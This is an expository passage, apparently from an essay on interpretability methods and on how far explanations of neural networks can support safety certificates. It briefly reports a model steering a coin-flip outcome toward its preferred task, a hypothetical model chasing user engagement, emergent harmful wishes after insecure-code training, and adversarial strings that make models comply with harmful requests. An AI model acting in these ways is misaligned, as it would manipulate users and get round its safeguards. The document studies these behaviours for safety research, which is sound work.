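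Their remedy is to find the inputs that the description fits. They swap values between pairs of inputs in both directions, and look for a large set of inputs in which nearly every pair behaves as predicted. In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about them with over 98% accuracy. They hypothesised that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs behaved as predicted. The set they found consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the hypothesis made poor predictions for the six in the middle. The model answered those questions correctly too, so a test of its answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

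In a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, a direction meant to represent the language spoken in a city scored 14.3% overall, but around 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones.

This kind of sorting could be very useful for a certificate. For Gemma, a classifier learned to use the model's sparse autoencoder features to recognise inputs on which the position hypothesis works, and the hypothesis was 98% accurate on the inputs it picked out. A description that is nearly always right in a recognisable region is more useful than one that is right 78% of the time for unknown reasons. But the region comes from sampled inputs, and the classifier's test used more inputs of the same kind. Li, Tan and colleagues also say that most of their hypotheses have a single variable, and that errors may accumulate when several interact.

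### Extracted automata

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It has a fixed number of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol, and a rule for which final states mean "accept". Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Small automata are attractive as explanations because a person can read them and a computer can check them exhaustively.

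Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and update an internal state. They used a 1987 learning algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which can be answered by only running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network. If it isn't, the answer must include a string on which they differ.

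Nobody has a practical way to answer the second query exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it. They divide the network's possible internal states into regions, starting with a single region, and build an automaton whose states are the regions. They then compare it with the automaton proposed by the learning algorithm. If the two disagree, running the network on a suitable string shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string goes back to the learning algorithm as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, the procedure splits one and compares again. It stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

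This turned out to be a good way to find mistakes. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. By the rule of three, 2,000 tests without an error put its error rate below about 0.15% on strings like those in the test. The extraction soon showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The researchers write that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores.

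It was much less successful at explaining that network. The last automaton extracted before the time limit had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings. Extraction worked well on networks that had learned a simple rule properly. In 36 of 54 experiments on small random languages, it recovered exactly the language the network was supposed to learn. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) reports the same pattern for transformers. The method recovered the correct automaton whenever the transformer had learned its language, and otherwise kept producing larger automata until time ran out. The method is therefore least likely to give a certifier a short explanation of the networks that most need one.

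A small automaton can also be wrong. In one of the 54 experiments, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata the procedure compares doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the earlier example about increasing sequences, adds a statistical guarantee. Its automata have memory slots, which let them express rules like "each peak in the price is higher than the last". An ordinary automaton can't do this for arbitrary numbers. The method compares the automaton with the network on random samples and also checks whether a small change to an input would flip the automaton's answer. If so, it runs the network on the changed input. If the network's answer flips too,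 the method has found a real weakness in the network. If not, it has found an error in the automaton and corrects it through further learning.

Because the method never looks inside the network, it works on any architecture, but its guarantee is only statistical. Weiss and colleagues do look inside, which helps them find disagreements but gives no limit on the disagreements they miss. (Other researchers extract decision trees from networks that control machines, so that software can verify the tree.)

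### Internal states in words

Automata suit short strings and narrow tasks. For language models, researchers have tried to translate activations directly into words.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read individual neurons, comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It starts from a simple measurement: if someone changes the residual stream slightly at one layer, how does its value at the final layer change? For small changes, the answer is approximately a matrix of numbers, called the Jacobian. The researchers compute this matrix at many positions in a thousand prompts, including the effect on later positions, and take the average. The result is one fixed matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

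scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that it uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

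The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from what happens in one prompt, but it also discards information. If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. The basic version also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The Anthropic researchers found that most of the model's features lie outside the space that the lens describes, and that the model could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences when they suppressed that space. A worrying computation could therefore happen outside the space, and the lens wouldn't show it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* treats the space as only an approximation, hopefully a useful one, to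 the model's working space.

Evidence on the lens's accuracy is mixed. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* compares it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final reading step directly to earlier layers. The logit lens did better on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This suggests that anyone applying the lens to a new model should check its accuracy first, but it isn't strong evidence against the lens's results on Claude, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

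Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since developed an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. They report, as an early result, that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

A more flexible approach is to train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested such models, which they call activation oracles. The oracles could recover information that a model had learned in fine-tuning, even when that information was not in the prompt, and they were the best of the methods compared on three of four tasks.

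Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so they don't need a set of correct descriptions to learn from. The structure is that of a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. The researchers found that the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative over training.

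But a false description can still help with reconstruction, for example by mentioning a topic that often goes with the activation's real content. Fluent reports also make it hard to tell what came from the activation and what came from the reporting model. Millicent Li and colleagues found in 2025 that methods of this type could pass some of the usual tests with no access to the target model's internal states. In controlled experiments, the reports often reflected information from the reporting model rather than the target model. A fair test therefore needs facts that the reporting model could not have guessed or worked out from the prompt. Karvonen's fine-tuning tests come closer, but they measure success on chosen questions, not how much of the activation a report leaves out.

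### Theories of a model's character

The broadest descriptions cover the behaviour of the whole model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and people can mostly predict a chatbot's behaviour by considering what that character is like.

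Some high-level descriptions are built by collecting experimental results and finding a theory that fits them, rather than by aligning variables with neurons. One such theory says that if training rewards a model for giving a certain reply to a certain request, the Assistant will become more like the sort of person who would give that reply. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can make it express a wish to harm people. It would also explain why the effect goes away when the training prompts ask for insecure code, since an obliging programmer would then write it too. The theory has some internal evidence as well, because a feature that controls this kind of misbehaviour in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

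The theory is short but quite useful, because it yields predictions about training that nobody would get from a list of neurons. But it includes no estimate of how often it is wrong, and several known failures don't fit it easily. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect before correcting itself. Near-gibberish strings found by automated search can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly, much as a drunk author might write a character badly. They may well be right, but a certificate has to cover the chatbot's actual output, so a harmful answer counts as a failure whether it comes from the character or from a poor simulation of it.

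Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the theory is. They describe a model that learns to switch between characters until it finds one that keeps the user engaged. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it, and someone who knew everything about each character would still miss this.

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that the model prefers and one that it avoids, and had it continue the user's text. In one case, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before its Assistant training, the same model gave each result a probability of about 50% across the variants they tried. The Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks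 and colleagues don't think that results like this settle how complete their theory is.

### The case for working from the top down

Some researchers think that high-level descriptions are the only realistic option. In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that it may be impossible to compress the workings of a huge model into something a person can grasp. They compared AI systems to complex systems such as the weather, which scientists don't study by tracking each particle. They recommended starting with large-scale patterns in a model's activity, such as those associated with honesty, and moving to finer detail only where necessary.

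They are probably right about the difficulty, and the hardness results for circuit discovery support this. But the comparison is less reassuring about guarantees. Geiger and colleagues also compare networks with weather and economies, but they add that researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which meteorologists can't do with the weather. Researchers can therefore check a high-level description of a network in detail even when a complete low-level account isn't possible.

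High-level descriptions of gases and weather also work partly because no one arranges the molecules, so small details mostly average out. An attacker searching for a string that breaks a language model chooses the small details deliberately, and has no reason to choose ones that average out.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to approximate explanations altogether and urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions. She argued that an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the model any more. She concluded that every explanation is wrong somewhere, and that if a tenth of a model's explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

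The first step works for an explanation that takes the same inputs as the model and gives the same outputs without more computation. When Weiss and colleagues recover an automaton that matches a network exactly, people may as well use the automaton. But an explanation can be exactly true without being able to replace the model. In the toy network that compares two temperature readings, the output is always at least 98% of the higher reading. This statement is short and has no exceptions, but it doesn't determine the output for readings of 3 and 7. It is enough to prove the 5.85 limit, which "reports the higher reading" could not establish, because 98% of 6 is 5.88.

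An exact explanation may also use concepts that only the network can recognise. For example, "The car brakes whenever its camera network detects a stop sign" could be true without exception, but it couldn't replace the network because it doesn't specify how to find stop signs in the pixels. Rudin's argument therefore shows only that a simple explanation can't reproduce everything a complicated model does. Exact explanations of the properties that a certificate needs are still possible.

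Philosophers of science have disputed the second step, from "wrong" to "untrustworthy". Will Fleisher argued in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that explanations of AI systems can work like idealised models in science, which give understanding even though parts of them are false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law is very accurate for air at room temperature and pressure, which shows that the molecules' size and attraction hardly matter under those conditions.

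Emily Sullivan replied to Rudin in a 2024 paper on separating idealisation from deceptive explanation. Sullivan accepted that falsehood alone isn't the problem, since science depends on deliberate distortions, but argued that researchers have to show that each distortion is legitimate. Sullivan judged that some of the leading methods for explaining AI decisions failed this test.

The gas law passes because physicists know where it breaks down, such as at high pressure or close to the point where the gas turns to liquid, and can calculate corrections. Few descriptions of neural networks have such well-understood limits, though Li, Tan and colleagues take a step towards this by sorting inputs. If an explanation is wrong on 10% of inputs and people can recognise those inputs in advance, they can rely on it for the other 90% and handle the rest separately. If nobody knows which 10% it is, Rudin's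 warning still applies, at least for high-stakes uses. The explanation may still help someone understand the model, which is mainly what Fleisher was defending, but a certificate based on it could guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 10%.

Rudin recommended using a model that people can read in the first place, which is good advice where such a model exists. One of Rudin's examples was a set of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Nobody has a comparably readable general-purpose language model. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a step in that direction, but they still need too much computing power to be a practical replacement.

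## Measuring how far an explanation departs from the network

Researchers usually report a score that is easier to compute than a limit on how often, or how far, an explanation and a network disagree. Most of the common scores are averages.

### Loss recovered

Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a language model gave to the token that actually came next. To score an explanation, researchers make the model run as the explanation describes, for instance by replacing some activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and measure the loss again. For a baseline, they also measure the loss after ablating those activations altogether. Then

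loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss under the explanation) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If the three losses are 6.0, 2.4 and 2.0, the explanation recovers (6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the loss.

This percentage depends a lot on the baseline. If a harsher ablation had raised the loss to 10.0, the same explanation would have scored 95% without being any more accurate.

The score also hides how the damage is distributed across tokens. The 0.4 rise in average loss in this example could mean that every token became a little harder to predict, with the probability of the right one falling by a third. It could also mean that 96% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the other 4% rose by 10, which makes the right token about 22,000 times less likely. Even a score of 99.99% would allow a rise of 10 on one token in 25,000.

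Errors can also cancel out, because loss compares the model with the text, not with the explanation. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time disagree on 20% of inputs if they never make mistakes on the same ones. An explanation can even score above 100%. The modular-addition network got slightly better at its task when researchers removed the part they hadn't explained, so the explained part alone would have had a lower loss than the full network.

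Some researchers instead use KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. This stops errors on different inputs from cancelling out, but the average KL divergence can still be low even if a few errors are very large.

### Causal scrubbing

Loss recovered summarises the end result. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proposed a way to test claims about what the parts of a network do. The method, causal scrubbing, swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true. Such a swap should make no difference, whereas a swap in an interchange intervention should change the output in a predicted way.

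Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts on the method, includes a network that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Here is a simplified version of such a test. Suppose the hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, part B checks that no bracket closes before its partner opens, and nothing else matters. The procedure is:

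1. Choose an input, such as "(())", which passes both checks.
2. Choose a random sequence that also passes A's check, such as ")(", and copy A's activations from a run on it.
3. Choose another random sequence that passes B's check, such as "(()", and copy B's activations from a run on that.
4. Give every other component its activations from a run on a completely random sequence.
5. Let the network finish, and record its loss on the correct answer for the original input, which is "balanced".
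6. Repeat this for many inputs and average the losses.

Neither ")(" nor "(()" is balanced, so the network will output "balanced" only if A and B carry the information the hypothesis assigns to them. Researchers can then calculate loss recovered, using a run on random activations as the baseline. If the hypothesis also describes how A computes its output, they repeat the procedure inside A with fresh random inputs.

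A high score means that the details the hypothesis ignores make little difference on average. But a vague hypothesis easily scores well because it ignores very little. For example, "the whole network computes whether the sequence is balanced" would score well for any network that does the task, but it doesn't explain how the network does it. We therefore learn little from the score unless we also know how much the hypothesis claims.

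The full method also takes a lot of computation. It treats each path through a network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) left it out of their experiments in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* for this reason.

### The choice of ablation

Most tests of circuits are simpler. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define such a test, including the size of the components, the values that replace their activations, and whether to replace a component's whole output or only its connection to one other component. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

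The main example is a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should continue with "Mary". The usual metric is the share of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that the circuit preserves. If the gap between the two names' scores is 3.0 in the full model and 2.7 in the circuit, the circuit gets 90%.

If researchers set every activation outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to perform the whole task, including recognising that a name should come next. If they instead use average activations over similar prompts, the averages still contain whatever those prompts have in common, such as the need for a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. A circuit could easily do well on this second task and badly on the whole one, and Miller and colleagues conclude that published scores reflect the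 researchers' methods as well as the circuits.

The direction of the test also affects the result. One test runs a normal prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt with different names. Another runs the prompt with different names and restores only the circuit's normal activations. Both seem to test whether the circuit is sufficient, but the second may overstate what the circuit does on its own, because information from the normal prompt can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections that aren't part of it.

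For a certificate, the replacement values have to count as part of the explanation. A circuit with fixed averages in place of the rest of the network is a definite program, with a definite rate of disagreement with the network. Different averages give a different program with its own rate, so a score measured with one set of averages can't support a certificate based on another. Barez and colleagues also see a need for standard ways to evaluate claims about mechanisms.

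### Checking the steps as well as the output

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both judge an explanation by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that a valid explanation should also match the network at each step along the way. They divide the network into stages, divide the explanation into the same number of stages, and supply translations in both directions between the network's activations and the explanation's terms. Their four axioms each have to hold on all but a fraction ε of inputs, at every stage:

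- Prefix equivalence: if the network and the explanation both run from the start to the end of this stage, the network's translated activations match the explanation's state.
- Component equivalence: if this stage of the explanation starts from the network's own translated activations, its result matches the network's next state.
- Prefix replaceability: if the explanation runs to the end of this stage and the network finishes the job from there, the final answer is the same.
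- Component replaceability: if the explanation replaces only this stage of the network, the final answer is the same.

The prefix axioms are there because small errors can build up. If an explanation has 20 stages and each is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20%. With 100 stages, that bound reaches 100%, so the component errors alone would give no guarantee.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle has five true-or-false variables and ten conditions, such as "x is true or y is false", and the question is whether any assignment of values satisfies all ten. The transformer answered 99.76% of test puzzles correctly. In their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer test different assignments, and the network answers "yes" if any of these neurons fires.

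The first stage matched on every test puzzle. With 80,000 puzzles, this puts its error below about 0.004% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For the neurons, they compared a simple description, in which a neuron fires if any of certain assignments works, with a more detailed one based on decision trees. These are the upper 95% limits on the errors:

| Description of the neurons | Error in the neurons' states | Error in the final answer |
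|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Detailed | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple description is worse than the other at predicting which neurons fire but about four times better at predicting the answer. The α + ε argument uses only the error in the final answer, so a certifier concerned with ordinary puzzles should prefer the simple description. The other description might be better for predicting what the network does with unfamiliar puzzles, but the experiment doesn't test this.

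The axioms also leave room for judgement about what counts as a match. The first stage scores perfectly if "x or y" counts as the same condition as "y or x". If the order has to match, the error rises to about 85%. Palumbo and colleagues also checked the account of the modular-addition network. It passed perfectly when they counted internal states with the same effect on the answer as equal. When they rounded the states to one decimal place instead, the second stage failed on every input. The looser standard is fine for a certificate about outputs, but it tests much less of the claimed mechanism.

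### Many explanations of one network

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

In one study, researchers ran every possible subnetwork of a neural network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These subnetworks had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be implemented. They found 159 ways to align an algorithm with the neurons that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

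The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which gives some reason to hope that models that perform many tasks are less ambiguous. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

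This also happens with published explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right, although each explanation appeared valid.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply to this problem, that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control. If all the candidate explanations agree on the inputs where researchers have checked them, I think this reply would be enough for a certificate about those inputs, since any of the candidates gives the same bound.

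The 85 subnetworks agree when the inputs are zeros and ones, but they may disagree when an input has another value, such as 0.5, and the tests give no reason to trust one over another.

Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend fruitfulness, meaning success at predicting data that wasn't available when the explanation was written. Fruitfulness is more useful to a certifier than simplicity because explanations that fit the old data equally well may make different predictions about new data. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

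### Translations that do the work

Causal abstraction relies on a translation between activations and the variables of a simple model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text.

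If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can recognise the input and look up the value the algorithm computes for it. When a swap changes that value, the translation can write in activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The translation is then carrying out the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice by testing Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task with John and Mary. Their simple model had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible translation, models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples, even though they couldn't do the task. High accuracy on fresh inputs therefore doesn't rule out a translation that performs the task itself. Running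 a random model without any swap would expose the problem, because its answers would be wrong.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as the rotations used in distributed alignment search. With these, the 410-million-parameter model approached a perfect score only as it learned the task, as it should under a sensible measure. But there is good evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and a linear translation could miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation to allow.

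The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In one experiment, an algorithm that copied part of the input stayed at about 50% even with a flexible translation, probably because the translation was still too small. A reasonable precaution is to report the score at several levels of complexity, along with random networks' scores at each level.

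### Random networks as a control

Sparse autoencoders need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other passages.

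The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in smaller ones. A further control gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that words had no consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. The trained and random models also tended to be closer to each other in reconstruction accuracy than either was to this control.

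These descriptions of random networks may be true. Words appear in text in a sparse and orderly way, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to find it. A feature that responds to one word can be easy to describe correctly even if it has nothing to do with a learned skill.

A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random networks still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results against random networks and measuring abstractness directly. This would catch methods that find structure regardless of what a network has learned, but passing such a test doesn't limit how often an explanation can disagree with the network.

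### Stable explanations

A circuit can also change when researchers swap a few of the examples they used to find it. *Certified Circuits* addresses this weakness by deleting examples at random and running any circuit-finding algorithm on those that remain. It does this 1,000 times and keeps only the components that appear consistently.

In the main image experiments, each example had a 60% chance of deletion, and a component had to appear in more than 95% of runs. Changing one example affects only the 40% of runs in which it survives, so it can lower a component's rate of appearance by at most 40 percentage points. A component above 95% therefore stays above 55%. The circuit is stable in the sense that each of its components still appears in a majority of runs. The guarantee has 99.9% confidence but covers only one edit at these settings. Larger datasets allowed guarantees for up to 59 edits.

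The guarantee covers only the circuit, and the paper's results show that the network can behave very differently. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94% of the time. So, averaged over the classes, the circuits were right and the network was wrong on at least 87% of photographs.

The paper presents this as an improvement, and it may be one for someone who wants to find the parts of a network that recognise crocodiles. (Each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.) But the circuit is nearly useless as a description of what the network does with these photographs. *Certified Circuits* warns against treating a certified explanation as a complete account of a model. Hadad, Katz and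 Bassan's method proves that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs, which is closer to what a certifier needs, but so far the method works only on small networks.

### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

Better measurements can't remove the disagreement between a network and a much simpler explanation of it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a short proof based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation gives the same output as a network on every input, any program that computes the explanation also computes the network's function, so the network's shortest program can't be longer than the explanation's. Therefore, if the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the network's, the two must differ on at least one input.

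This makes the first step of Rudin's argument precise, but it applies to the function a network computes, not to the size of its files. The modular-addition network has many thousands of weights, but if it always gives the right answer, its function fits in one line of code, so a one-line explanation can describe its answers exactly. Nobody knows the shortest program that computes the same function as a large language model, and there is no general method for finding such programs.

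The proof also doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or by how much. Suppose a network follows a simple rule except when it receives one particular password of 1,000 random bits. The rule is about 1,000 bits simpler than the network and wrong on exactly one input. If another network follows the rule on every input but adds a complicated pattern of errors in the eighth decimal place, the rule is wrong on almost every input, but by so little that it hardly matters. Rao also argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once. The proof above doesn't establish this, because an error on one input, or in the eighth decimal place, may well be negligible.

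Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, reach a related conclusion for models whose outputs are partly random. Anyone with a complete description of a model could use its predictions to compress the correct answers to questions. The description and the compressed answers together can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the answers. So if the answers are complex and the model predicts them well, a complete description of the model must be long.

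How long a complete description must be depends on the answers. If a typical answer takes 10,000 bits to specify and the model's predictions reduce that to 2,000, a complete description needs at least about 8,000 bits. That is only around 1,000 characters of text, which is easy to read. The true minimum for a language model is presumably far higher, but this bound doesn't prove it. The bound is more restrictive for detailed images, which can take millions of bits. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, rather than aiming for complete faithfulness.

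### Rare and harmless disagreements

Whether these unavoidable errors invalidate a certificate depends on what it guarantees. Suppose an explanation never violates a safety requirement but disagrees with the network on one input in a million. Over a billion uses, the network would then violate the requirement at most about 1,000 times on average, which might be acceptable for a spelling checker. But a low error rate doesn't protect against someone who knows the password in the example above, and it isn't enough for a certificate that covers every input.

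Harmlessness is more useful, because it can protect even a certificate of that kind. In the α + ε argument, ε can be replaced by the fraction of inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree and the network violates the property. If the two disagree on 1% of inputs, proving that nine-tenths of those disagreements are safe reduces this term from 1% to 0.1%. If all of them are safe, the disagreements add nothing to the bound.

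For example, the explanation that the toy network comparing temperature readings "reports the higher reading" is wrong whenever b is higher, but only because the network's output is too low. A certificate that the output never exceeds 10 therefore needs no margin for error, while a certificate that it never falls below some limit needs a margin of 0.2. The average size of the errors would be the same in both cases.

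## Turning an explanation into a proof

An error that can only go in a safe direction does not invalidate a certificate. A verifier can therefore look for a simple description that gives, for each input, a range guaranteed to contain the network's output, rather than one that is close to the network on most inputs. For the toy network that compares two temperature readings, one such description is "the output is between 98% and 100% of the higher reading". "The output is between 0 and 10" is also always true, but much less informative.

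If every value in the range is safe, the network is safe, without adding ε. So a guarantee proved for an enclosing description also holds for the network, even if the description is very crude. A description with a tiny average error may not provide any guarantee about the network.

### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Verifiers build these ranges by following the computation through the network. The toy network's neuron replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Two such neurons are enough to show what can go wrong:

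f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x) rises from 0 to 1. After that both terms grow at the same rate, so f(x) stays at 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1]. The simplest verifier, which uses interval arithmetic, reasons like this:

1. x is in [0, 2], so ReLU(x) is in [0, 2].
2. x − 1 is in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) is in [0, 1].
3. The lowest possible difference is 0 − 1 and the highest is 2 − 0, so f(x) is in [−1, 2].

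This is correct, but the range is three times as wide as it should be. An output of −1 would require x to be 0 in the first neuron and 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring the fact that both receive the same x. In a deep network, the excess width carries over from each layer to the next, and each layer usually adds more.

One remedy is to split the input range into smaller ranges. For x in [0, 1], the same three steps give exactly [0, 1]. For x in [1, 2], they give [0, 2], which is still too wide. Splitting [1, 2] in half gives [0.5, 1.5] for each half. Further splitting brings the bounds arbitrarily close to the true range, but each split adds computation.

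Another remedy is to use bounds that depend on x. On [0, 2], ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 1) is between x − 1 and x/2. Subtracting shows that f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2 and at most x − (x − 1) = 1, where the x's cancel because both bounds are written in terms of x. The range is therefore [0, 1], found without any splitting.

Modern verifiers combine these ideas in a loop of abstraction and refinement. They start with a loose enclosure of the network's behaviour (the abstraction) and check the property on it. If the property holds there, it holds for the network. If the check fails, the verifier can run the network on an input suspected of violating the property. A real violation disproves the property. If it was a false alarm, the enclosure is too loose, and the verifier refines it, often by treating the cases where a neuron is on and off separately. With 30 undecided neurons, there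 could be 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Good bounds usually rule out most of them early, but if the verifier runs out of time, it reports "unknown".

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where the organisers run every entry on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later, the competition still compared tools on scalability and speed, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

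The most studied property is local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. A typical question is whether any image within a small distance of a particular photograph would get a different label. One image classifier from the competition has 72 filters, which produce about 6,100 values for each image, and a leading tool can usually answer such questions about it within minutes. Each answer applies only to images close to the photograph in question.

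Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) tentatively claims the first end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million parameters, GPT-2 small. Some of its results concern whether an attention head still attends most to the same word under every small change to the numbers that represent the words of a sentence. In the first layer, these results are proofs. Deeper in the network, the method has to bound the error of a straight-line approximation, but in practice it takes the largest error found by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, which is encouraging, but the true error could still be larger than this estimate.

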